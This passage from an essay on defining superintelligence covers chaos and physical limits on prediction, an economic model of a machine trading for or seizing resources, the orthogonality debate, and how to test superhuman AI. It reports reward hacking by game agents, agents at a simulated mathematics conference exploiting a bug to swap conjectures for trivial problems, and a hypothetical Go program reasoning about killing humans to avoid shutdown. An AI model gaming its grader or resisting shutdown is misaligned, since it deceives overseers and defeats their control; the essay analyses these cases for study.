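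Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how quickly the errors grow on a simplified pinball table. Three round disks stand in a triangle. Each has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is 5 cm. There is no friction, and the aim is to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible. Imagine two launches in exactly the same direction, a tiny distance d apart:

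1. The balls hit the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points, where the surface faces in slightly different directions. These directions differ by an angle of at least d/R.
2. Reflection doubles the difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other.
3. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least (2L/R) × d apart.

With these measurements, 2L/R is 5, so each bounce makes the error at least five times as large:

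error after N bounces ≥ 5ᴺ × d

If two balls start an atom's width apart, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, they are 2.4 cm apart after 12 bounces. One could then hit the centre of a disk while the other missed it. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict a ball's path for more than 12 bounces.

Heninger gets the figure of 12 bounces by treating the width of an atom as the limit that quantum mechanics sets on how precisely the ball can be placed. But the uncertainty principle allows much greater precision for a steel ball of about 80 grams, which by a rough calculation raises the limit to around 20 bounces. Twelve is still a reasonable practical figure because the atoms on the surfaces of the ball and the disks vibrate with heat, and the argument works almost as well with 20.

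More importantly, extra precision helps very little. If a player can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, the error grows to the radius of a disk after about three bounces. A machine that placed the ball a million times more precisely would get only eight or nine more bounces before the error grew that large.

The same calculation applies to the weather. If an error doubles every t days, measuring k times more precisely extends the forecast by

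t × log₂ k days

If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measuring 1,000 times more accurately extends the forecast by about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20. The gain is probably smaller in the real atmosphere, because very small errors grow faster than large ones.

Heninger and Johnson accept that chaos leaves a lot predictable. In simple chaotic systems, averages are often reliably predictable even when individual events are not. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Oslo on a particular day next January, but January will almost certainly be colder than July. In more complicated systems, the averages themselves may change chaotically. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which might make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. This is only slightly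 reassuring, because an advertiser can succeed without knowing what any one customer will think on a given day, as long as enough customers buy the product.

### Controlling what nobody can predict

Heninger then argues that someone who can't predict a system can't plan a strategy that works consistently. In the online discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, several readers accept the mathematics but reject this step. Heninger notes that professional players avoid the chaotic parts of the table. They catch the ball with the flippers and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. According to one comment, professionals can go for days without losing a ball and stop mainly because of fatigue. The limit of 12 bounces is therefore almost no guide to how high a player can score.

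Frequent corrections can replace long forecasts. If the player could nudge Heninger's ball after every bounce, the error would grow only fivefold between corrections. If each correction were accurate to within a tenth of a millimetre, the ball would never be off by much more than half a millimetre. A real example from the discussion is the tokamak, a fusion device that confines extremely hot gas with magnetic fields. The gas is chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but fast control systems can hold it in place without being especially intelligent.

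*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would apply equally to people, who still plan successfully all the time. Chaos would be a serious obstacle to superintelligence only if people had already found nearly all the regularities in the world, which is hard to believe while science is still making progress.

These replies show that a machine can have great power over a system without being able to predict it far ahead. But control has requirements that prediction doesn't. The tokamak's controller needs a continuous connection to sensors, magnets and electricity. Even a far more intelligent machine couldn't confine the gas without access to the magnets.

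### Six limits on power

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would apply to any ASI. The table gives one consequence of each.

| Limit | Why it applies | One consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Signals cannot travel faster than light, and computing needs energy and space | A machine on Earth cannot steer a vehicle on Mars from moment to moment, because a signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes each way |
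| Real time | Some processes are too complex to simulate accurately | Finding out whether a vaccine still protects people after ten years takes ten years, unless an earlier sign is reliable enough |
| Moving matter | Building things takes time, energy and materials | Melting a tonne of steel takes roughly 350 kilowatt-hours of heat, however clever the furnace's designer |
| Observation | Measurements are imprecise and records are incomplete | Sophocles wrote more than 100 plays, of which seven survive complete. If no copies of the others exist, reasoning alone cannot restore the text |
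| Computational complexity | The work needed to solve some problems exactly grows too quickly with their size | No machine will play provably perfect chess |
| Logic | Some well-defined questions have no general method of solution | No program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever finish running |

The limit from logic is that no machine can always tell correctly whether a given program will finish, which Alan Turing proved in 1936. If such a machine existed, a programmer could write a program that uses the machine to predict whether the program itself will finish, and then does the opposite. The program would run forever if the machine predicted that it would finish, and stop if the machine predicted that it would run forever. The prediction would be wrong either way, and greater intelligence wouldn't help. But the proof shows only that every such machine must fail on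 some programs. It could still be right about nearly all the software that people use.

Physics limits brute-force computation. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A data centre with a gigawatt of power could therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. Chess has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, so erasing a single bit for each would take the data centre about 45 million years. Examining each position would require far more than one bit, though a cleverer method might not have to examine them all.

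### What the limits leave open

These limits rarely determine whether an ASI could do a particular thing. Genewein and colleagues say that their list gives no easy way to predict whether an ASI could "cure" ageing, simulate a full human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. They give the example of chess, where perfect play is out of reach, but this hardly matters in practice because programs already play extremely well by searching only a tiny part of the possible games. Results about computational complexity usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases, and a good approximate answer can take much less computation.

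To rule out a useful feat, a theory would have to show that even good approximations are hard to find. Genewein and colleagues say that much less is known about this, but a proof that OpenAI released in October 2026 helps. It settles Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the result implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding an approximation even slightly better than a standard method provides is NP-hard. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most experts think that no such method exists.

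One of these problems is to divide the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least about 87.8% of the best possible result, and the new proof implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard. If the experts are right, even an ASI would have no fast method that guaranteed 90% on every network. It might still exceed 90% on nearly all networks of practical interest, because the limit applies only to guarantees, which must cover the worst case.

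Limits that rest on a conjecture can also turn out to be false. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The task is to find out whether any combination of answers satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables. Each extra variable doubles the number of combinations, and the hypothesis was that no method could avoid exponential growth in solving time in the hardest cases. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in October 2026 that their models had independently refuted it. A list written a year earlier of things no superintelligence could do might well have included solving 3-SAT in less than exponential time.

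The refutation has no practical use so far. Anthropic's method beats brute force only on puzzles with more than 10^10,000 variables, which nobody could write down because the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, adds that the result does not show that P equals NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. A theoretical limit can therefore make no difference to how useful machines are in practice, whether it has been disproved, like this one, or still holds, like the limit on perfect chess.

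Genewein and colleagues add that for many problems it may be impossible to know how good the approximations are without finding and running them. They therefore suggest relying first on experiments, such as measuring how performance changes as systems grow and extending the trend. Such forecasts have often been accurate for larger models of the same family, but they have also failed. They think nobody can say today whether an ASI could cure all kinds of disease or make fusion power work.

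### Limits on everyone

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that Heninger and Johnson had merged the question of what no mind could do with the question of how far a machine could surpass people. He imagines an AI that directs trillions of robot bodies and can do whatever 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people could do together if each thought at 100 times human speed. It would not be all-knowing, but it would be far more capable than humanity. It would take about a hundredth of a second to put in the 300,000 expert-years of work of DeepMind's hypothetical group.

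Byrnes is right about the overall gap, because human institutions face the same limits from physics, logic and chaos, and most are nowhere near them. On some individual tasks, though, a shared limit does close the gap. For example, a superintelligence could predict the result of a fair coin toss no better than a person could before the coin was thrown. Heninger and Johnson similarly say that a machine has little room to surpass people when a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, or so hard that no intelligence could do it well. They accept that many other tasks leave plenty of room.

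Failing to outperform humans at tasks with little room for improvement shouldn't disqualify a machine from being superintelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition already excludes these tasks, while under DeepMind's they have to be among the exceptions allowed by "virtually all".

### Resources that people control

Intelligence can only partly make up for a lack of resources. In the pinball discussion, one reader pointed out that even a perfect Go player would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones. Another replied that people are trying to give AI systems as many stones as they can. Both points are sound. What a superintelligence could achieve would depend on what it controlled at the start and what people let it acquire.

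Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, uses a simple model to examine when a superintelligence would trade for resources and when it would steal them. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own, and it gives no weight to human welfare. Thompson first assumes that people can punish theft, then removes their protections.

| Situation | What people can do | What the machine does |
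|---|---|---|
| Governments can punish the machine | Impose fines or cut off its electricity and computing power | Buys zinc, provided that punishing theft costs people less than putting up with it |
| The machine is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals | Move some of their production to a rival's territory | Takes a moderate amount, if it is patient enough |
| The machine has no serious rivals | Produce less after a large theft | Taxes people and leaves them enough to keep producing, if it is patient enough |
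| The machine has only one chance to take zinc | Produce only enough for themselves | Pays in advance for more zinc, if it does not mind the delay too much |

In the third situation, let S be what the machine gains by taking everything at once, T what it gains each year from taxes, and s what it can still take each year after a large theft. Let δ be the value today of one unit of zinc next year, between 0 and 1. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ), while stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

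δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10 (invented figures), the machine taxes people as long as it values next year's zinc at least two-thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it doesn't age and can back itself up. He concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can neither punish the machine nor escape it, and it cares little about the future. Designing AI to care only about the short term, as some safety researchers have suggested, could therefore backfire by making theft more attractive.

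The model depends on people remaining useful. If the machine could seize the mines and run them with robots, it might still get 40 units a year after the theft. Then s equals T, the right-hand side becomes 1, and no amount of patience would make taxing the better choice. Thompson's answer is comparative advantage. Even if the machine were better than people at mining, it might prefer to use its computing power on harder problems and leave the mining to them. But this doesn't show that the zinc would be worth the land, food and energy people use. Farmers kept far fewer horses after they bought tractors, even though horses could still pull ploughs.

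Thompson also considers a machine that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests people might pay it to stop. That would work only if they had something it wanted, and a self-sufficient machine might want very little.

In this model, even a hostile superintelligence would have reasons to bargain as long as AI depends on mines, power stations and chip factories that people run. How long it would need those people is mainly a question about robots and supply chains, which a definition of superintelligence cannot answer. Some writers go further and argue that power matters more than intelligence when judging the risks.

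### Why the definition should leave them out

If superintelligence required unlimited knowledge or power, no physical machine could qualify. People could dismiss a system that outperformed every research field because it couldn't forecast the weather two months ahead. Comparing the system with human groups avoids this problem, since those groups can't make such forecasts either.

Leaving unlimited power out of the definition also means that calling a machine superintelligent does not settle questions that need their own evidence. Meeting DeepMind's threshold would not by itself show that a machine could cure ageing, or that nobody could switch it off. To judge whether it could cure ageing, researchers would need to know what makes people age and which treatments are possible. Whether anyone could switch it off would depend on who controlled its computers and electricity.

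Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, argues that people may come to see a superintelligence as godlike and stop questioning its decisions. He compares this with how nobody checks the answer when a one-dollar calculator multiplies two five-digit numbers. That trust is reasonable for multiplication, which has one correct answer and a well-tested method, but it would be risky to trust a plan to contain a pandemic in the same way, because the machine might lack vital data.

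A superintelligence could be the cognitive reference point in nearly every field and still make serious mistakes, as long as human institutions would have made more. National weather services already set the standard for tomorrow's forecast, although they are sometimes wrong and can predict little about a particular day next month.

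## Why superintelligence would not have to be benevolent

A machine that made fewer mistakes than any human institution could still use its abilities for harm. Whether it would do so depends on its goals, which most definitions of superintelligence leave out. Some people expect a superintelligence to be good because it is intelligent. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists "Superintelligence is Benevolence" among common objections to worrying about AI. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett) describes a milder form of this idea, an unspoken assumption that a system that performs better will also be safer.

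It is easy to confuse three claims about intelligence and goodness:

- Greater intelligence guarantees good goals.
- Greater intelligence makes good goals more likely.
- Intelligence has no bearing on goals.

Someone who defines superintelligence by ability has to reject only the claim that it guarantees benevolence. They can still expect most intelligent machines to be benevolent, just as someone can believe that doctors are healthier than average without believing that a medical degree prevents illness.

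### The orthogonality thesis

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence would not have to be benevolent. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis were intelligence and the other final goals, nearly every point on the graph would represent a possible agent.

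Bostrom bases his argument on a definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A search for the best plan can serve any goal. Software that finds the fastest route to a hospital can also find the fastest route away from a bank robbery. Bostrom's own examples are an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay and one whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He allows a few exceptions, none of which rules out bad goals. For instance, a very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

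The Legg-Hutter score is neutral about goals in the same way. Genewein and colleagues note that it covers all computable reward functions. If it includes an environment that rewards an agent for curing patients, it also includes one that rewards infecting them, since reversing the reward makes the program that describes the environment only slightly longer. An agent with a very high score would be good at both curing and infecting patients.

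*Arguing orthogonality, published form* defends a narrower version of the thesis in three steps:

1. Superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as theoretical ideals such as AIXI and as physically possible agents.
2. If people can build human-level AI, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals.
3. The same is true of any superintelligence that people could build, directly or through other machines.

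AIXI gives little support to claims about what people can build, because nobody can build AIXI. Evidence from real training is more useful. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung points to reinforcement learning, in which developers specify a reward and the system learns to collect more of it. Developers can use almost any reward, provided that the system receives it often enough to learn from. Systems that play video games often become very good at pursuing a pointless goal, such as collecting points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing as intended. Dung leaves open whether developers could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence with such a wide choice of rewards.

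### The case that reason leads to morality

The strongest opposing view comes from Immanuel Kant, who thought that reason requires moral behaviour. One of his examples is a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he won't. The lie works only because most people keep their promises. If everyone acted as he does, nobody would believe such promises, so he can't consistently want everyone to follow his rule. Kant thought that a fully rational agent would see this and keep its word. On this view, if greater intelligence makes machines more rational, it should also make them more moral, whatever goals their developers gave them.

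David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, and that a person must also want something. On his view, a machine could know that lying is wrong and lie anyway.

Hume's view supports the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom says the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, a machine might have a stronger desire for something else, or it might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. He also separates intelligence from rationality, using the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner. So even if Kant was right that a fully rational agent is moral, a superintelligence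 could be immoral because it was not fully rational in Kant's sense.

*The domain of orthogonality* disagrees, arguing that if moral truths motivate by themselves, they rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) sets out what has to be true for morality to govern every superintelligence.

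| Premise | Usual name | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Some moral claims are objectively true | Moral realism | The machine has no objective morality to discover |
| Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn which ones | Moral cognitivism, in Häggström's sense | The machine never finds the moral truth, or gets it wrong |
| Any such agent that knows them acts on them | Moral internalism | The machine knows what is right and doesn't care |

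Häggström calls the combination of these three premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Intelligence guarantees goodness only if all three are true.

Few specialists seem to accept both moral realism and internalism. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower. Many internalists also hold only a weak version, on which moral judgements motivate psychologically normal people, or motivate them only when no stronger desire overrides them, and this does not guarantee that a machine would act on its moral judgements.

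Dung argues that even if the strong version of internalism is true, a superintelligence could still do wrong. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers and give wise advice but feel no inclination to follow it. A strong internalist would accept that such a person could exist but deny that the professor sincerely judges anything to be wrong. Likewise, if a machine called killing wrong and then killed everyone, a strong internalist would conclude that it had not made a real moral judgement.

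A critic could answer that a machine incapable of real moral judgement falls short of humans in an important domain, and so isn't superintelligent. The requirement of breadth would then make benevolence part of the definition. But DeepMind's definition compares performance, so a machine that gave better ethical advice than a large group of experts would pass that part of the test even if it didn't care about the advice. The testers would have to agree on what counted as better.

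Even a machine that followed the true morality might be dangerous to people. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book about what would follow if the true morality required producing as much pleasure as possible. The machine would have a moral reason to turn all the matter it could reach, including human bodies, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and the machine would convert the other galaxies.

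### Whether intelligence makes goodness more likely

The philosopher Peter Railton argues for a weaker link. According to Dung, Railton thinks that learning to notice what matters morally and learning to notice other important features of the world may depend on each other. If so, developers could not easily remove a system's moral sensitivity without damaging its other abilities. Railton draws partly on evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. Dung replies that sensitivity to moral facts is still an ability, and a machine could use it for any purpose. A fraudster, for example, also benefits from knowing what other people consider fair.

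In a short summary of his paper, Dung repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. The point is weaker than it sounds because two German winners of the Nobel Prize in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were committed Nazis, and nearly half of Germany's doctors joined the party. The regime also drove out many leading scientists because they were Jewish, so we can learn little from their opposition about the effect of intelligence.

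Even if more intelligent people tend to be more benevolent, the same might not be true of machines. Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical in structure. He argues that human minds form a small cluster among all possible minds. Today's language models may be closer to that cluster than the machines he imagined in 2012, because they learn from human writing. That is a reason to expect them to have some human-like values, but human writing includes cruelty and fraud as well as kindness.

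### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis but reject a common argument that uses it. They set the argument out as follows:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
- Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction.

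They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, which would make the argument invalid. The claim about control concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal.

Müller and Cannon then apply each meaning of "intelligence" consistently. If it means general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, and a machine with much greater general intelligence should be able to do so too. If it means only instrumental intelligence, the claim about control looks doubtful instead. A chess program finds excellent moves but has no information about the world beyond the board, so it can't plan to take over the electricity supply.

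Müller and Cannon imagine a much-improved version of AlphaGo. Writers on AI risk expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and even that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet they don't expect it to realise that "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." Müller and Cannon call this limit arbitrary. The program would have to look beyond the game to become dangerous, and they ask why it would then stop short of questioning its goal.

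Häggström replies that the line follows from the machine's goal, because the thoughts on one side help the machine win at Go. The machine can also consider thoughts on the other side, but it need not accept them. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "important" means "important for winning at Go", the claim that something matters more than winning is also false. This reply assumes that no objective standard of importance exists, or that the machine would not act on one.

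Häggström explains why a machine might keep its goal after reflecting on it. Suppose a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It needs a standard to compare the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. Protecting ecosystems would lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. It would switch in special cases where switching leads to more paperclips. In one of his examples, a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine adopts the new goal, and offers 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does.

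Häggström admits that this defence is partly circular. It assumes that a machine can have a stable goal of making paperclips, which would be false if moral truths motivated every sufficiently intelligent agent. The defence works best for a machine with a single, clear goal. People often revise their goals because they have several vague ones that conflict. A machine trained on human examples and many different rewards might likewise have vague, conflicting goals, and reflection could change them considerably.

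Müller and Cannon are right that the ability to reflect on goals belongs to general intelligence, but they don't show that reflection would lead every generally intelligent machine to good goals. They accept that a moral insight might fail to motivate a machine, though they think anyone who relies on this possibility has to argue for it. Häggström and Dung do argue for it. Müller and Cannon also accept that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

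### Why the definition does not imply hostility

According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any goal can go with high intelligence, including helping people or being cruel to them. Bostrom adds that the thesis concerns only what is logically possible, so it doesn't imply that building a superintelligence with a chosen goal would be easy, even for someone who knew how to build one.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that a defensible claim about what is possible can turn into a much stronger claim about what is likely, which exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. This criticism is fair where it applies. Almost none of the possible ways to arrange a pile of bricks makes a house, but builders make houses all the time because they don't arrange bricks at random, and developers don't pick an AI's goals at random either.

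Developers may still fail to give a system the goals they intend, as happened with the game-playing systems that moved in circles. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar problem in a recent case study of AI agents trying to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial problem. Many others copied the trick, while some denounced it, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Agents with the same task and the same opportunity to cheat behaved in opposite ways. The case study doesn't show what caused the difference, but it is a reason to examine conduct separately from mathematical ability.

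Cooperation also needs its own test. The tasks in the Legg-Hutter score include every computable cooperative task, so a system with a very high score would be able to work well with others, but it might not choose to. Genewein and colleagues expect that building a highly cooperative superintelligence will take careful training and testing beyond today's practice of measuring scores on many mostly static tasks. A machine with no ill will could also harm people who were in its way, which is a matter for risk assessment.

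### Names that include values

Some companies add a word to "superintelligence" to describe how the technology should behave or whom it should serve. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) announced a new team at Microsoft AI, which he heads. He describes superintelligence by ability, as AI that far exceeds human performance at all tasks. His "humanist superintelligence" is very advanced AI that always serves people, stays within limits and remains under human control.

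The word "always" makes this a description of an aim. No level of ability ensures that a system will serve people, and Suleyman says that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how developers could contain and align a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. If the definition of superintelligence included "humanist", a system that surpassed every research field and then escaped its operators would not count as superintelligent, and people would need another word for the kind of system that worries them most.

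Microsoft's plans also treat capability and control as separate, because they involve a trade-off between the two. According to *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), the company will put human control first, even if that means less than maximum capability.

Humanist superintelligence might not be superintelligence in DeepMind's sense. Suleyman wants systems that specialize in particular domains, partly because he thinks they would be easier to control. His leading example is a medical system that solved 85% of a set of very difficult diagnostic cases, compared with about 20% for the best doctors. But the system covers only one domain, as AlphaFold does.

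People also disagree about which values the name should include. Suleyman writes that "humans matter more than AI". A forum post sharing his essay, also titled *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, calls the essay an honest attempt to grapple with the future but raises the concern that this principle could become an excuse to ignore how people treat digital minds. Researchers who disagree about this principle can still agree on whether a machine outperforms a team of doctors.

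Meta's "personal superintelligence" mainly concerns who would use the technology. In July 2025, its head, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that he wanted to bring it to everyone, to help people pursue their own goals. This plan doesn't specify how capable the system must be, and it leaves the choice of goals to the users. A personal superintelligence that did exactly what its owner wanted could therefore be very bad for other people.

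## Testing AI against whole research fields

Nobody can test DeepMind's threshold directly, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks built on it would be impractical. The human side of the comparison would take about 300,000 expert-years for one task. If each expert cost $100,000 a year (an invented figure), each task would cost $30 billion, and the definition covers virtually all tasks. The testers would wait ten years for the result, by which time the AI would be long out of date. They would also need experts who worked as if it were 2010, which would be difficult because a geneticist could avoid using CRISPR but could hardly forget that it exists.

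Ordinary benchmarks don't solve this, because a system that answers every question correctly might be slightly or vastly better than the test requires. Systems also reach full marks sooner and sooner after a benchmark appears. Genewein and colleagues describe a wider "Evaluation Problem". Once a system exceeds human level, people can no longer supply reference answers or mark its work, at least not fast enough, and scores on many separate tasks may not combine into a measure of general ability. Automatic marking is risky because AI agents trying hard to score well may find bugs in the marking software, as one did at the simulated mathematics conference. Nobody has yet designed a finite, practical test of general superhuman intelligence.

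### Tests that need few people

Genewein and colleagues suggest several substitutes. One is a zero-sum contest between AIs. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 10 out of 11. If each new program beats the last by that margin, ratings keep rising long after people can no longer compete. But a contest only measures skill at that contest, and all the players may share a weakness that none of them exploits. KataGo, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, was far stronger than any professional. In 2023, the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat it in 14 of 15 games, using a simple encircling tactic that another program had discovered.

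AI systems could also write the tests. One system sets problems, another solves them, and the setter makes them harder whenever the solver succeeds. As with Hernández-Orallo's sequences, the setter can be the weaker of the two. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but recovering them from the product may take years. But a setter produces only problems whose answers it can generate and check, so a machine could pass such a test by factoring enormous numbers and still be unable to plan a vaccination programme.

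Compression is a more general measure. A system reads a text and, before each symbol, assigns a probability to every symbol that could come next. If it gave the actual symbol a probability of p, a computer can store that symbol in about

−log₂ p bits

Text that a system gives a probability of 1/4 takes two bits to encode, and text it gives a probability of 1/2 takes one, so better predictions make a smaller file. Testers don't need model answers, because they can check the predictions against the text itself. However, the file size doesn't reflect how much each prediction matters. In a report on a drug trial, a system might save thousands of bits by guessing the wording and only one by correctly predicting whether the drug worked.

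Testers could instead set an open-ended goal with a measurable result, such as scientific progress. This kind of test is closest to what a research field does, but Genewein and colleagues point out that feedback is sparse, which makes the test slow and its results noisy. A system that discovers nothing this year might be weak or just a month away from an important proof.

### Famous problems that AI solved in 2026

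Mathematics has many open problems that the field has tried and failed to solve. When an AI solves one, those failed attempts serve as the human side of the comparison, so testers don't need to arrange it. AI settled the four problems below in 2026, one of them together with a mathematician.

| Problem | Dates from | Settled | Years open | How people checked the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | May | 80 | Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof |
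| Unique Games Conjecture | 2002 | October | 24 | The proof checker Lean |
| Exponent of matrix multiplication | 1969 | November | 57 | Outside researchers re-proved the faster method, and Lean checked the exponent |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November | 167 | Lean and several independent proof checkers |

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives roughly n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant, and Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. An internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with n^(1 + δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero. The grid's extra exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, while δ stays the same, so the ratio of the new arrangements' pair count to the grid's grows without limit.

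According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, who wrote a 19-page companion paper, and Will Sawin later sharpened the result by showing that δ can be 0.014. Tech Jack Solutions adds that the proof does not establish exactly how fast the largest possible number of pairs grows. Thomas Bloom, who in October 2025 had documented errors in earlier claims about Erdős problems, was one of the people who verified the proof.

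The Unique Games Conjecture concerns puzzles where each variable is given one of several colours. Each rule links two variables, and the colour of one determines the colour the other must have. In some puzzles, a good colouring satisfies 99% of the rules, while in others no colouring satisfies more than 1%. Subhash Khot conjectured that telling these two kinds of puzzle apart is NP-hard if there are enough colours.

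OpenAI released its proof on 6 October as one of 372 huge results, by Aaronson's count. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result used the equivalent of about three hours of thinking on ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

Human experts were also making progress on the problem. Rumours of OpenAI's proof reached Dor Minzer, a leading expert at MIT, on 11 September, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). Minzer had spent seven years on related questions and, with two doctoral students, had already proved a weaker statement related to the conjecture. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先* (2026) reports that they put their 95-page paper online three days later.

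The school method for matrix multiplication, a basic operation in computing, multiplies two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n³ steps. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to larger tables takes about n^2.81 steps, and decades of further work reduced the exponent to about 2.37. In October, OpenAI released a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, which Aaronson describes as a completely different approach. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026) describes the proof OpenAI added in November that no method can achieve a lower exponent. The AI's result contradicted many researchers' expectation that the lowest possible exponent was 2.

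### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis implies that a standard estimate of how many prime numbers lie below x is never off by more than about √x × ln x / 8π, once x is above a few thousand. For example, there are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and the estimate would be off by at most about 2.2 × 10¹². On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that Alpöge published only a four-page note and the Lean code, with no conventional paper.

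The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things that they and other volunteers established:

1. The library's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is correct. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Alpöge's code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it.
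3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files passed, and a second, independently written checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on.

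Alpöge and Claude both contributed to the discovery. In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge writes that he had Claude work on combining two ideas from a simplified setting and guided it to the right analogous situation. He says Claude far outpaced him from there. He thinks one of its suggestions, about how many times to repeat a certain construction, would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

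### Work at which AI still falls short

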